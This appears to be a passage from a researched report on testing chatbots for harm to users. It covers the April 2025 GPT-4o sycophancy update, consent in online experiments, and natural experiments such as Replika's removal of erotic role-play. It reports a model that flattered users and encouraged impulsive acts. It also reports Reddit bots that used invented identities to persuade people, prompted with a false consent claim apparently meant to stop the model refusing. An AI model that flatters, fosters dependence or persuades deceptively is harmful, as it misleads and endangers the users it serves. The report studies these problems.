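Because the underlying chatbot stayed the same, the test gives good evidence that engagement tuning brought people back. It doesn't show what changed in the replies, which might have become more flattering, more suspenseful or better written. Comparing the drafts that the reward model chose with those it rejected would help identify the change. The published measures also left out well-being, so the extra returning users may have been better or worse off.

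The version that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective of the three at bringing people back. So a company that says it does not try to maximise time spent could still be tuning its chatbot for engagement.

Engagement also depends on things other than the content of replies. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter. If an update makes a model both faster and more flattering, some of the extra use may come from its speed.

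### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more detailed account.

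OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

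Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

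By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker posted what he said were the old and new prompts. The old one included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the prompts are genuine, the old instructions may have contributed to the problem along with the training.

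OpenAI also said it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, "although we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because OpenAI does not describe any test that would have provided it. The company could have generated replies to a random sample of conversations with memory on and off. Researchers later ran a similar comparison with simulated users and found that memory made several models more sycophantic, though by very different amounts.

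### What the New York Times found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a November New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI narrowed many candidate models down to a handful for A/B testing. The article is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The winning version was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

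OpenAI then rolled back to GG, a version from late March. GG was apparently sycophantic too, since Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". Comparing GG with the more sycophantic version it replaced would therefore understate the total effect of sycophancy.

The two accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI's own account attributes it to several changes. The best way to settle this would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal, keep the other changes and measure how sycophantic it is. Neither account describes such an experiment, which would not need live users.

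OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, had said that the company was changing how it used feedback and improving how it measured long-term usefulness. But in October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A count of daily users can't distinguish people who return because a chatbot is useful from people who return because they have become dependent on it.

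### Why the test missed the problem

The main reason is that OpenAI counted approval and return visits as success. If flattery makes people rate replies higher and come back more often, a more sycophantic model will score better. Testing on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

The focus on short-term feedback may have mattered less. Sigerson and colleagues report that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But they note that reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook once weakened its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

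Flattery might follow the same pattern, appealing to people at first and then less over time. In the month-long trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, friendlier chatbots lost much of their initial lead in engagement. But even a two-year test of return visits would show only whether flattery eventually drives people away. Users who became dependent would keep returning and so would count as successes.

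Another problem was combining changes that had passed separate tests. Suppose a model chooses between an honest reply and a flattering one during training. The main reward signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while signals based on users' approval score them 0.6 and 0.9. Two planned changes would each shift a quarter of the total weight to approval. With either change alone, the honest reply would still score higher (0.75 to 0.675), but with both, the flattering reply would (0.75 to 0.70).

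| Changes made (invented figures) | Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one | 25% | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Both | 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With each change alone, the honest reply still earns more reward than flattery, so testing the changes separately would show little cause for concern. When the changes are combined, flattery earns more. This could explain why OpenAI saw no warning in its earlier tests. It can't explain why OpenAI missed the problem in the final A/B test, because that test used the combined version.

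### Counting rare harms

A company with hundreds of millions of users can detect changes in rare events that no academic trial could detect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Suppose OpenAI wanted to know whether a feature raised that figure by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each group:

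n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the starting rate and δ is the difference to detect. The rounded constant 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With p = 0.0015 and δ = 0.00015, n is about 1.07 million.

A trial with 1,000 people in each group would produce an average of 1.5 cases without the feature and 1.65 with it, a difference far too small to detect. Two groups of 1.07 million would be about 0.24% of the more than 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the feature had the same effect on all 900 million, an extra 135,000 people a week would show these signs.

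Such a result would still be weak evidence that the feature harmed an individual plaintiff. A 10% rise means a relative risk of 1.1, so the formula for the probability of causation gives a 9% chance that the feature caused the harm in any one case.

The calculation also assumes that software identifies these users correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives. Suppose the true rate is 0.10%, and the software catches 80% of these people but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. The measured rate would still be about 0.15%. If the true rate rose by a tenth, to 0.11%, the measured rate would rise only to about 0.158%, and the company would need about 3.7 million users per group to detect the change.

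A feature can also change what people tell the chatbot. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot had memory made about 10% more personal disclosures. If memory made suicidal users 10% more likely to mention their plans, the rate measured from chats would rise by 10% even if nobody became more suicidal. A company could check this by sending users with and without memory the same confidential questionnaire outside the chatbot.

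### Tests that could separate the features

To measure effects that build up slowly, a company could use a holdout group, a random set of users who go without a feature for a long time. Facebook did something similar when it limited some users' notifications to the most relevant ones. They spent less time on the site at first, but more than the comparison group after a year. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that companies often leave holdouts running and end them without learning anything. It recommends them only when there is a strong reason to expect people's responses to change over time. Chatbot memory seems a good candidate, since the chatbot's record of the user grows with every conversation.

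A holdout can measure the effect of one feature only if both groups get all the other updates. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments withhold a growing set of changes from the same group, so they measure the combined effect of those changes.

A factorial test can separate the effects of changes that a company plans to release together. Testing the three changes OpenAI named in April 2025 (the thumbs signal, the memory change and the fresher data) would require eight versions, one for each combination. Every user would count towards the estimate for each change, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so about 2.13 million people in total would be enough to detect a 10% rise in the suicide-related measure from any one change.

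Detecting an interaction of the same size between two changes would take four times as many people, or about 8.5 million, which is still less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The main obstacle may be the cost of training. A company can often switch memory on or off in a finished model, but it must train separate models to test a reward signal or new data.

None of these designs would help if the company measured only engagement. It could also send a short well-being questionnaire to a random sample of users in each group. To detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, it would need about 40,000 answers per group, which means 800,000 invitations per group if 5% of people responded. Most research trials are too small to detect such a difference. However, people who feel attached to their chatbot might be more willing to answer, so the company would have to check whether response rates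 differed between the groups.

The company should also decide in advance how much evidence of harm would end the test, because checking repeatedly increases the risk of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. When the outcome is a sign of suicidal planning, a false alarm might delay a release by a few weeks, while a missed effect could contribute to deaths. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence to stop a test than to launch a feature.

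According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven online platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more. Their published examples come from Google Search, Facebook, Pinterest and Airbnb and concern advertising, notifications and prices. They say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots.

The changes OpenAI has publicly promised mostly concern what the model writes. After the rollback, it said it would improve its A/B tests and block releases over behavioural problems even when those tests looked good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, and in February 2026 it announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. OpenAI did not mention a long-term holdout, a factorial test or a live experiment that measures users' well-being in any of these statements, though it may run them privately.

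OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80% in real conversations. It did not say whether fewer users became reliant, which a randomised comparison of the old and new versions could have shown.

### Who can see the results

Plaintiffs can request A/B test results through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI said a court had coordinated multiple mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, which may spare plaintiffs from requesting the same documents separately.

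The most useful records would include the results for versions that OpenAI rejected and a log of which version each user had. Users in the A/B test received HH before its public release, so the release date alone isn't enough to determine which model a plaintiff was using. Courts often keep commercially sensitive documents confidential, so an expert witness might see results that other researchers never do.

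Regulators can also demand information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies. It asked how they make money from user engagement and how they test for negative effects, particularly on children, before and after release. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave them 45 days to respond. The inquiry is a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC usually publishes the findings of such studies in aggregate, so they might not show what a particular feature did.

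In October 2026 the FTC went further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describes an investigation into consumer harms, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links the subpoenas to public concern about the most advanced models. An inquiry focused on safety incidents may not cover tests of a chatbot's personality or memory.

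European law may give independent researchers a more direct route. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

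Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA lets vetted researchers request data to study such risks and to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. This data could plausibly include A/B test results. Other researchers can get only data already publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which would not include those results.

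It is unclear whether these rights cover ordinary conversations. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided this. Designation requires 45 million monthly users in the EU, so smaller companion apps could have none of these duties even if their users are more attached to them.

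## The ethics of experimenting on users

Testing whether a feature harms people means giving it to some people and withholding it from others. Suppose a chatbot company with 100 million users plans a feature that, unknown to anyone, causes a psychiatric crisis in one user in 10,000 each month, on top of the one in 1,000 who would have a crisis anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the company would need to give the feature to about 1.6 million people for a month and compare them with the same number without it. The test would harm about 160 people. Launching the feature to everyone would harm about 10,000 a month, and nobody could tell them apart from the 100,000 whose crises had other causes.

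This comparison favours the test only if the company would otherwise have launched the feature. If it would have dropped the feature on suspicion alone, the test harms 160 people who would have been safe. The company decides whether to launch, so "we would have launched it anyway" is a weak defence. Either way, the 160 face a risk mainly for other people's benefit, and in an ordinary A/B test they don't know about it.

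### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known dispute about consent to an online experiment concerns Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For a week in January 2012, the researchers changed the selection of friends' posts that 689,003 people saw in Facebook's News Feed. Anyone who viewed Facebook in English was eligible.

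Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. In one experiment, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the feed loaded. The other experiment did the same with negative posts. Each experiment had its own comparison group, whose feeds left out a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

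| Posts left out of the feed | Positive words written | Negative words written | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points | +0.04 points | −3.3% |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | −0.3% |

The middle columns show changes in the percentage of all words. People wrote about 200 words each that week, so someone who saw fewer positive posts would have written roughly one fewer positive word every five weeks. None of these effects exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. The study also measured words, which are a poor guide to mood, and had no way to detect whether someone who was already depressed got worse.

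Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. But this general policy did not mention that Facebook would hide their friends' happier posts for a week, or explain how to decline. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

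The journal did not retract the paper. Its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with people. He still considered it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

The paper describes the experiment as one of the tests Facebook continually runs on its feed. If the company had kept the results to itself, there would probably have been no scandal, which gives companies a reason not to publish.

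### Do people object to experiments, or to what they test?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) argues that people often dislike an experiment even when they would accept either of the options it compares. In the first study, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions that prevent infections. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on doctors' badges, some that the director put them on posters, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

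The pattern recurred in most settings across 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the four experiments where the team analysed participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, although the policies were also imposed without consent.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that this pattern can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose a caterer randomly serves guests a dessert with either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert, but 60% will object to the experiment because it might give them the one they can't eat. A fair test therefore compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the option they like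 less.

Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues simulated pairs of ratings, using a small new survey to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less-liked option 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. It persisted in the hospital scenario and in one about blood pressure drugs, which Dietvorst and colleagues attribute to the wording. In the hospital scenario, only participants who read about the experiment learned that the director knew of two ways to prevent deadly infections and gave each patient just one.

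Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn had reached a similar conclusion in six studies of their own, published in *Critical Condition* (2019). People accepted corporate experiments when they accepted every policy being tested, even if the experiment involved deception and lacked consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they also objected to the experiment, but less than to the policy itself.

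Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked 1,955 people to rate two options and an experiment comparing them, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings directly instead of simulating the comparison. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower on average than the option they liked less. About a quarter objected to the experiment but to neither option. But 37% ranked the experiment best of the three, so opinion was more divided than hostile.

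Mazar and colleagues later repeated one of the original studies and reproduced experiment aversion, but concluded from six modified versions that it doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) dispute that conclusion in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, partly because the modified versions changed so much. The aversion seems real in some scenarios, but how common it is remains unsettled.

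For chatbots, both sides would predict objections to a trial that gives people a deliberately manipulative companion, because many people would reject that companion even outside a trial. They differ over a trial that compares two acceptable products, such as a chatbot with memory and one without, which some people will also object to if Heck and colleagues are right. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes a passage from the 2019 paper about the danger that decision-makers will respond to such objections by skipping the test or running it in secret.

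Surveys like these can't show that an experiment is ethical, because even if a majority approves of a test on other people, that approval isn't consent from the people in it.

### Who has to ask permission

In the United States, the main rules for research on people are the Common Rule. It covers research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. An ethics board must approve the research, and researchers must normally obtain informed consent. The board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. It would be hard to show that a trial designed to detect psychological harm poses minimal risk. Research on children usually needs a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement.

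A company that pays for its own A/B tests usually falls outside the Common Rule, but Maryland extends the rule to research on people in the state, whoever funds it. The Food and Drug Administration also has its own consent rules for clinical studies of medical devices, which could include a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression.

Splitting the work between a company and a university can also remove the requirement for consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes an experiment with vaccine advertisements that ran on Meta's A/B testing system. The University of Texas at Austin exempted the experiment, and the researchers did not seek consent, because only Meta held data on individuals. This arrangement protects people's privacy but does not reduce any harm from the treatment itself. A chatbot that encourages dependence would harm users just as much regardless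 of who held the transcripts.

European data protection law has a similar gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, but consent is only one option, and a company may argue that it has a legitimate interest in testing its product. Health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent. Even then, a user who agrees to let a company analyse her messages has not necessarily agreed to let it change how the chatbot responds to her.

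Newer AI laws mostly restrict what a company may put in a test. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An operator could not lawfully drop those reminders for a random half of its teenage users in California to find out whether the reminders work.

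Some companies submit to review voluntarily. A Google DeepMind board chaired by independent academics approved Akbulut and colleagues' trial of memory. The UK AI Security Institute and an Oxford ethics committee both approved Kirk and colleagues' trial of friendliness. Both teams studied recruited volunteers, whereas the GPT-4o A/B test of April 2025 involved people who were just using ChatGPT.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

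Ethics approval does not guarantee that users have consented to an experiment. In April 2025, moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly tested AI persuasion on its users. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments. Some bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

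The researchers argued that asking for consent in advance was impractical. Yet iAfrica reports that their instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". They presumably included this so the model would not refuse.

The university's ethics committee had said that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but a spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval, though the principal investigator received a warning. It also reports that the committee now plans to review studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments.

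In the draft findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Some bots invented personal histories, so it is unclear how much of this effect came from their arguments and how much from the sympathy or authority their false identities earned. The researchers decided not to publish, which denies them a reward for breaking the rules but also means the public learned little from an experiment that put the forum's users at risk.

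Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the study unethical but defend experiments done openly. Volunteers can take part in research on harmful persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a model talk with 3,996 Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, arguing either for or against it. The model could raise or lower belief, and later corrections reversed the increase.

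### What a trial of a harmful feature would need

Before a trial, medical ethicists usually require real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. A memory feature plausibly meets this test, since it might deepen a user's delusion or might make the chatbot more careful with someone whose illness it knows about. A companion chatbot that makes people feel guilty for leaving does not meet it, because the guilt offers them no obvious benefit. A brief test with volunteers, like the one De Freitas and colleagues ran, is easier to justify than assigning someone to months with such a chatbot.

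Asking for consent can change a study's result. If a form says that the chatbot will try to make people attached to it, participants may resist, or look for signs of attachment in themselves. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) shows how much the presentation might matter. In a trial with 3,160 people, a chatbot that quietly argued against people's views on an economic policy for eight weeks shifted those views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. The open conversation was devoted to the policy, but the other chatbot raised its arguments only when the subject came up, so openness was not the only difference.

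A consent form can describe the risks without revealing the hypothesis. It could say that participants will get one of several versions of a chatbot, that some versions may leave some people more attached or distressed, and that the researchers will reveal at the end which version each person had. People who agree to this may differ from those who refuse, which limits how widely the result applies. This difference doesn't bias the comparison between versions, as long as the researchers assign them after people consent.

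Concealing more than this requires a stronger justification. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* says that psychologists' ethics codes allow deception only if the study has significant value and no honest method is feasible, and that researchers must explain the deception as early as they can. Akbulut and colleagues told all their participants, including those who dropped out, which version they had used, and let them have their data deleted, which one participant did. But an explanation repairs some harms better than others. The corrections in the conspiracy study replaced a false claim with a true one, and there is no equivalent for someone who misses a chatbot.

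Excluding at-risk people from a trial protects them but can hide the harm. Suppose a feature causes a crisis in 5% of people prone to psychosis, who make up 2% of users, and affects nobody else. Among 100,000 users, it causes 100 crises. If researchers screen out everyone who is prone to psychosis, a trial of any size will find no effect. The company could truthfully report that result while selling the feature to everyone.

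Researchers should also monitor participants and stop the trial if one version proves harmful. A committee independent of the company should make that decision, because the product team may have a stake in the launch. An estimate from a trial stopped early will usually exaggerate the harm, because trials tend to stop when chance has made the difference look unusually large. Stopping early is still justified when the outcome is a suicide attempt, but a court that later relies on the estimate should know about this bias.

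Finally, the researchers should register the trial in advance and commit to publishing whatever they find. Participants can hardly consent to a risk for the sake of public knowledge if the company may withhold the results.

### Taking a feature away, or offering a choice

If a suspect feature is already deployed, researchers can remove it for a randomly chosen group of users instead of adding it. Nobody gets more exposure than they would have had outside the trial. Removal might also benefit people at high risk, though a trial that added the feature would have to exclude them. These participants would still need clinical supervision, because losing a familiar companion can cause distress and the feature may have been protecting them.

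Taking away a harmful feature could also distress users, which would make the feature look beneficial. A company can avoid this by withholding a feature such as memory from a random half of new accounts, because those users have never had it. Comparing the two halves measures how memory affects people who start using it.

Offering everyone a choice respects users more than assigning them a version, but it brings back the confounding that randomisation removes. As a compromise, the company could show a random half of its users a message explaining how to turn memory off, then compare everyone who got the message with everyone who did not.

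Suppose the message leads 20% of people to turn memory off who would otherwise have left it on, and the whole group's average dependence score is 0.02 standard deviations lower as a result. If the message had no other effect, the entire difference comes from that 20%, so turning memory off lowered their scores by:

0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 standard deviations

This approach needs a much larger trial, because detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 25 times as many people as detecting one of 0.10. The message must also be neutral, since a warning about dependence might make people use the chatbot less whether or not they changed the setting. The estimate applies only to people whom the message persuades, and those most attached to a chatbot's memory of them would probably ignore the message.

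### When a safeguard removes the effect

Measures that protect participants can also remove the harm researchers are trying to study. Before their main trial, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. They changed the instructions to prevent this and ran further internal tests to check that the change worked.

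This was the right decision for the participants. But escalation is one way memory could do harm, for example if a chatbot that remembers Monday's quarrel makes it sound worse on Tuesday. If memory raises distress by 0.10 standard deviations and 0.06 of that comes from escalation, a trial that prevents escalation will measure an effect of 0.04, which is correct for a product with the same safeguard but too low for one without it.

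Which groups get the safeguard also matters. According to the paper, the researchers changed the instructions in every condition, which would keep the comparison fair. But the control chatbot's printed instructions lack the safeguard, so the trial may have compared a chatbot that had both memory and the safeguard with one that had neither. This could have made memory look safer than it is.

Kirk and colleagues' safeguards raise a similar problem. Every week they gave participants educational resources matched to their assigned topics, so people who discussed their emotions received different material from people who debated policy. That material might have offset some of the harm of the emotional conversations. The comparison between friendly and cold chatbots is less affected, because both kinds of chatbot were used for both kinds of topic.

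Researchers can recover some of the information lost when a safeguard prevents harm. They can test the chatbot without the safeguard on simulated users, with memory on and off, to see whether memory makes escalation more common. In the trial itself, they could let the chatbot behave normally until a monitor detects escalation, then intervene and count each intervention as an outcome. If they intervened 60 times with memory and 20 times without it, in groups of equal size, that would be evidence that memory leads to escalation, even if users in both groups were equally well at the end of the trial. The monitor would have to be equally accurate for both versions, and the researchers would still not know how many of the interrupted conversations would have ended in harm.

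## Natural experiments: updates, removals and rollbacks

Companies keep changing their chatbots for commercial or legal reasons, and researchers can study the consequences without exposing anyone to extra risk. Such a change is a natural experiment if some people or periods have a feature and others don't. Nobody assigned the feature at random, so researchers commonly use one of three designs to estimate what would have happened without the change.

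Suppose a company switches off its chatbot's memory feature in Germany on 1 June. German users' average dependence score is 2.0 in May and 1.7 in June, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives an estimated effect of a 0.3 fall. But if the score had already been falling by 0.1 a month, it would probably have reached 1.9 in June anyway, which reduces the estimate to 0.2. This second calculation is an interrupted time series analysis, which extends the earlier trend past the date of the change and measures how far the actual scores differ from it. It assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else affected the score around 1 June.

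Difference-in-differences uses the Austrians as well. If their score fell from 1.8 to 1.65 over the same month, the estimate is:

(1.7 − 2.0) − (1.65 − 1.8) = −0.15

Subtracting the Austrian change removes whatever affected both countries equally, such as a new model or the summer holidays. The countries can start at different levels, but the design assumes that their scores would have changed by the same amount if the company had done nothing. Researchers can check whether the scores moved in parallel before June, but not how the German score would have changed in June without the company's action.

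The third design needs a cut-off. If the company switched memory off for under-18s, researchers could compare users a few weeks short of their eighteenth birthday with users a few weeks past it. This design assumes that users just either side of the cut-off are alike on average in everything except access to the feature. That assumption fails if users can choose their side, for instance by lying about their age, or if something else in their lives changes at 18.

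### Replika removes erotic role-play

Until February 2023, paying users of Replika could have sexual conversations with their companions. On 3 February the Italian data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka, Replika's developer, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions then changed the subject when users flirted with them. On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their old companion, including erotic role-play.

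*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after two updates: Replika's removal of erotic role-play and ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forums and 15% in the ChatGPT forums also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

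An earlier preprint, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), analysed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. About 25% of posts were negative before the update and about 38% afterwards. Both analyses found a clear rise, but it was 13 percentage points in the preprint and 25 in the later paper, probably because the researchers changed how they classified posts or which weeks they included.

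To rule out a seasonal effect, De Freitas and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same weeks of 2022, when the daily share of negative posts fell by about 1 percentage point. In 2023 it rose by 11, so the difference-in-differences is 12 points. A similar comparison with a Replika update from June 2023 gave a difference of 15 points. Users therefore don't complain this much every February or after every update. But neither comparison removes the effect of other events in February 2023, such as news coverage of the Italian order.

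The number of posts also quadrupled, from 93 a day to 374, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. For example, a forum might have 900 contented members and 100 unhappy ones, each of whom posts once every ten days. It would get 100 posts a day, and 10% would be negative. If an update prompted the unhappy members to post every other day, the forum would get 140 posts a day and 36% would be negative, although no contented member had become unhappy. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 in the Replika data, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts, and part of that increase could have the same explanation. Following the same people through the update would help, provided the researchers could find out how those who didn't post felt.

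The posts themselves are better evidence than the percentages. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika. A man who writes that he is miserable because his companion now rejects him may be wrong about the cause, but he is probably right when the change was this sudden.

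It is less clear which part of the update upset people. Free users had never had erotic role-play, yet some complained that their companion's personality had changed. Luka may also have adjusted its filters several times. The loss of erotic role-play, the change in personality and the lack of warning all came within days of each other.

The rule Luka used in March allows a cut-off design that could avoid some of these problems. People who signed up in the last days of January could get erotic role-play back, but those who signed up on 1 or 2 February could not. If Luka chose the date afterwards, nobody could have signed up early to qualify. Both groups had used the feature for only a few days before losing it, so a difference between them after 24 March would mostly reflect having the feature rather than the shock of losing it. The groups would be small, because few people join in any one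 week and still use the app two months later. Reddit posts don't usually show when someone joined Replika, so the analysis would need Luka's records.

### A companion that seems to become someone else

The preprint also contains the most direct evidence on persona persistence, from two experiments in which companion app users imagined an update to their own companion. In the first, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 320 people to imagine either that the companion was unchanged or that it had turned cold and rejected them. Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 for the unchanged companion and 51 for the cold one. An option to restore the original reduced mourning for the cold companion to 39 but raised it for the unchanged companion to 16, perhaps because the option made people suspect a hidden change.

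When a companion chatbot turns cold, its character changes and it also stops acting affectionate, so people might mourn either loss. The second experiment, with 302 people, comes closer to separating the two because it included a change that did no obvious damage to the relationship.

| Imagined update | Companion seems a different one (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
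| Understands language much better | 46 | 21 |
| Can also love hundreds of other users at once | 57 | 40 |

Better language made the companion seem quite different but raised mourning by only 8 points. The companion with hundreds of lovers raised it by 26 points, compared with the roughly 11 expected if mourning rose in proportion to how different the companion seemed. A change of character may matter little unless it also damages the relationship. Alternatively, people may have mourned the old character, but the improvement in language partly made up for it. The researchers' statistical model favours the second explanation, but that part of the evidence is observational.

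People also aren't very good at predicting their own grief. A more realistic trial could give volunteers a companion for a month, then replace it for a random half with an equally warm one that has a different sense of humour and different habits. If those volunteers were more distressed than the rest, the cause would be the change of character and not a loss of warmth. To study the effect of persistence, researchers would need to give other volunteers a companion whose character varied from the first day and compare how attached the groups became.

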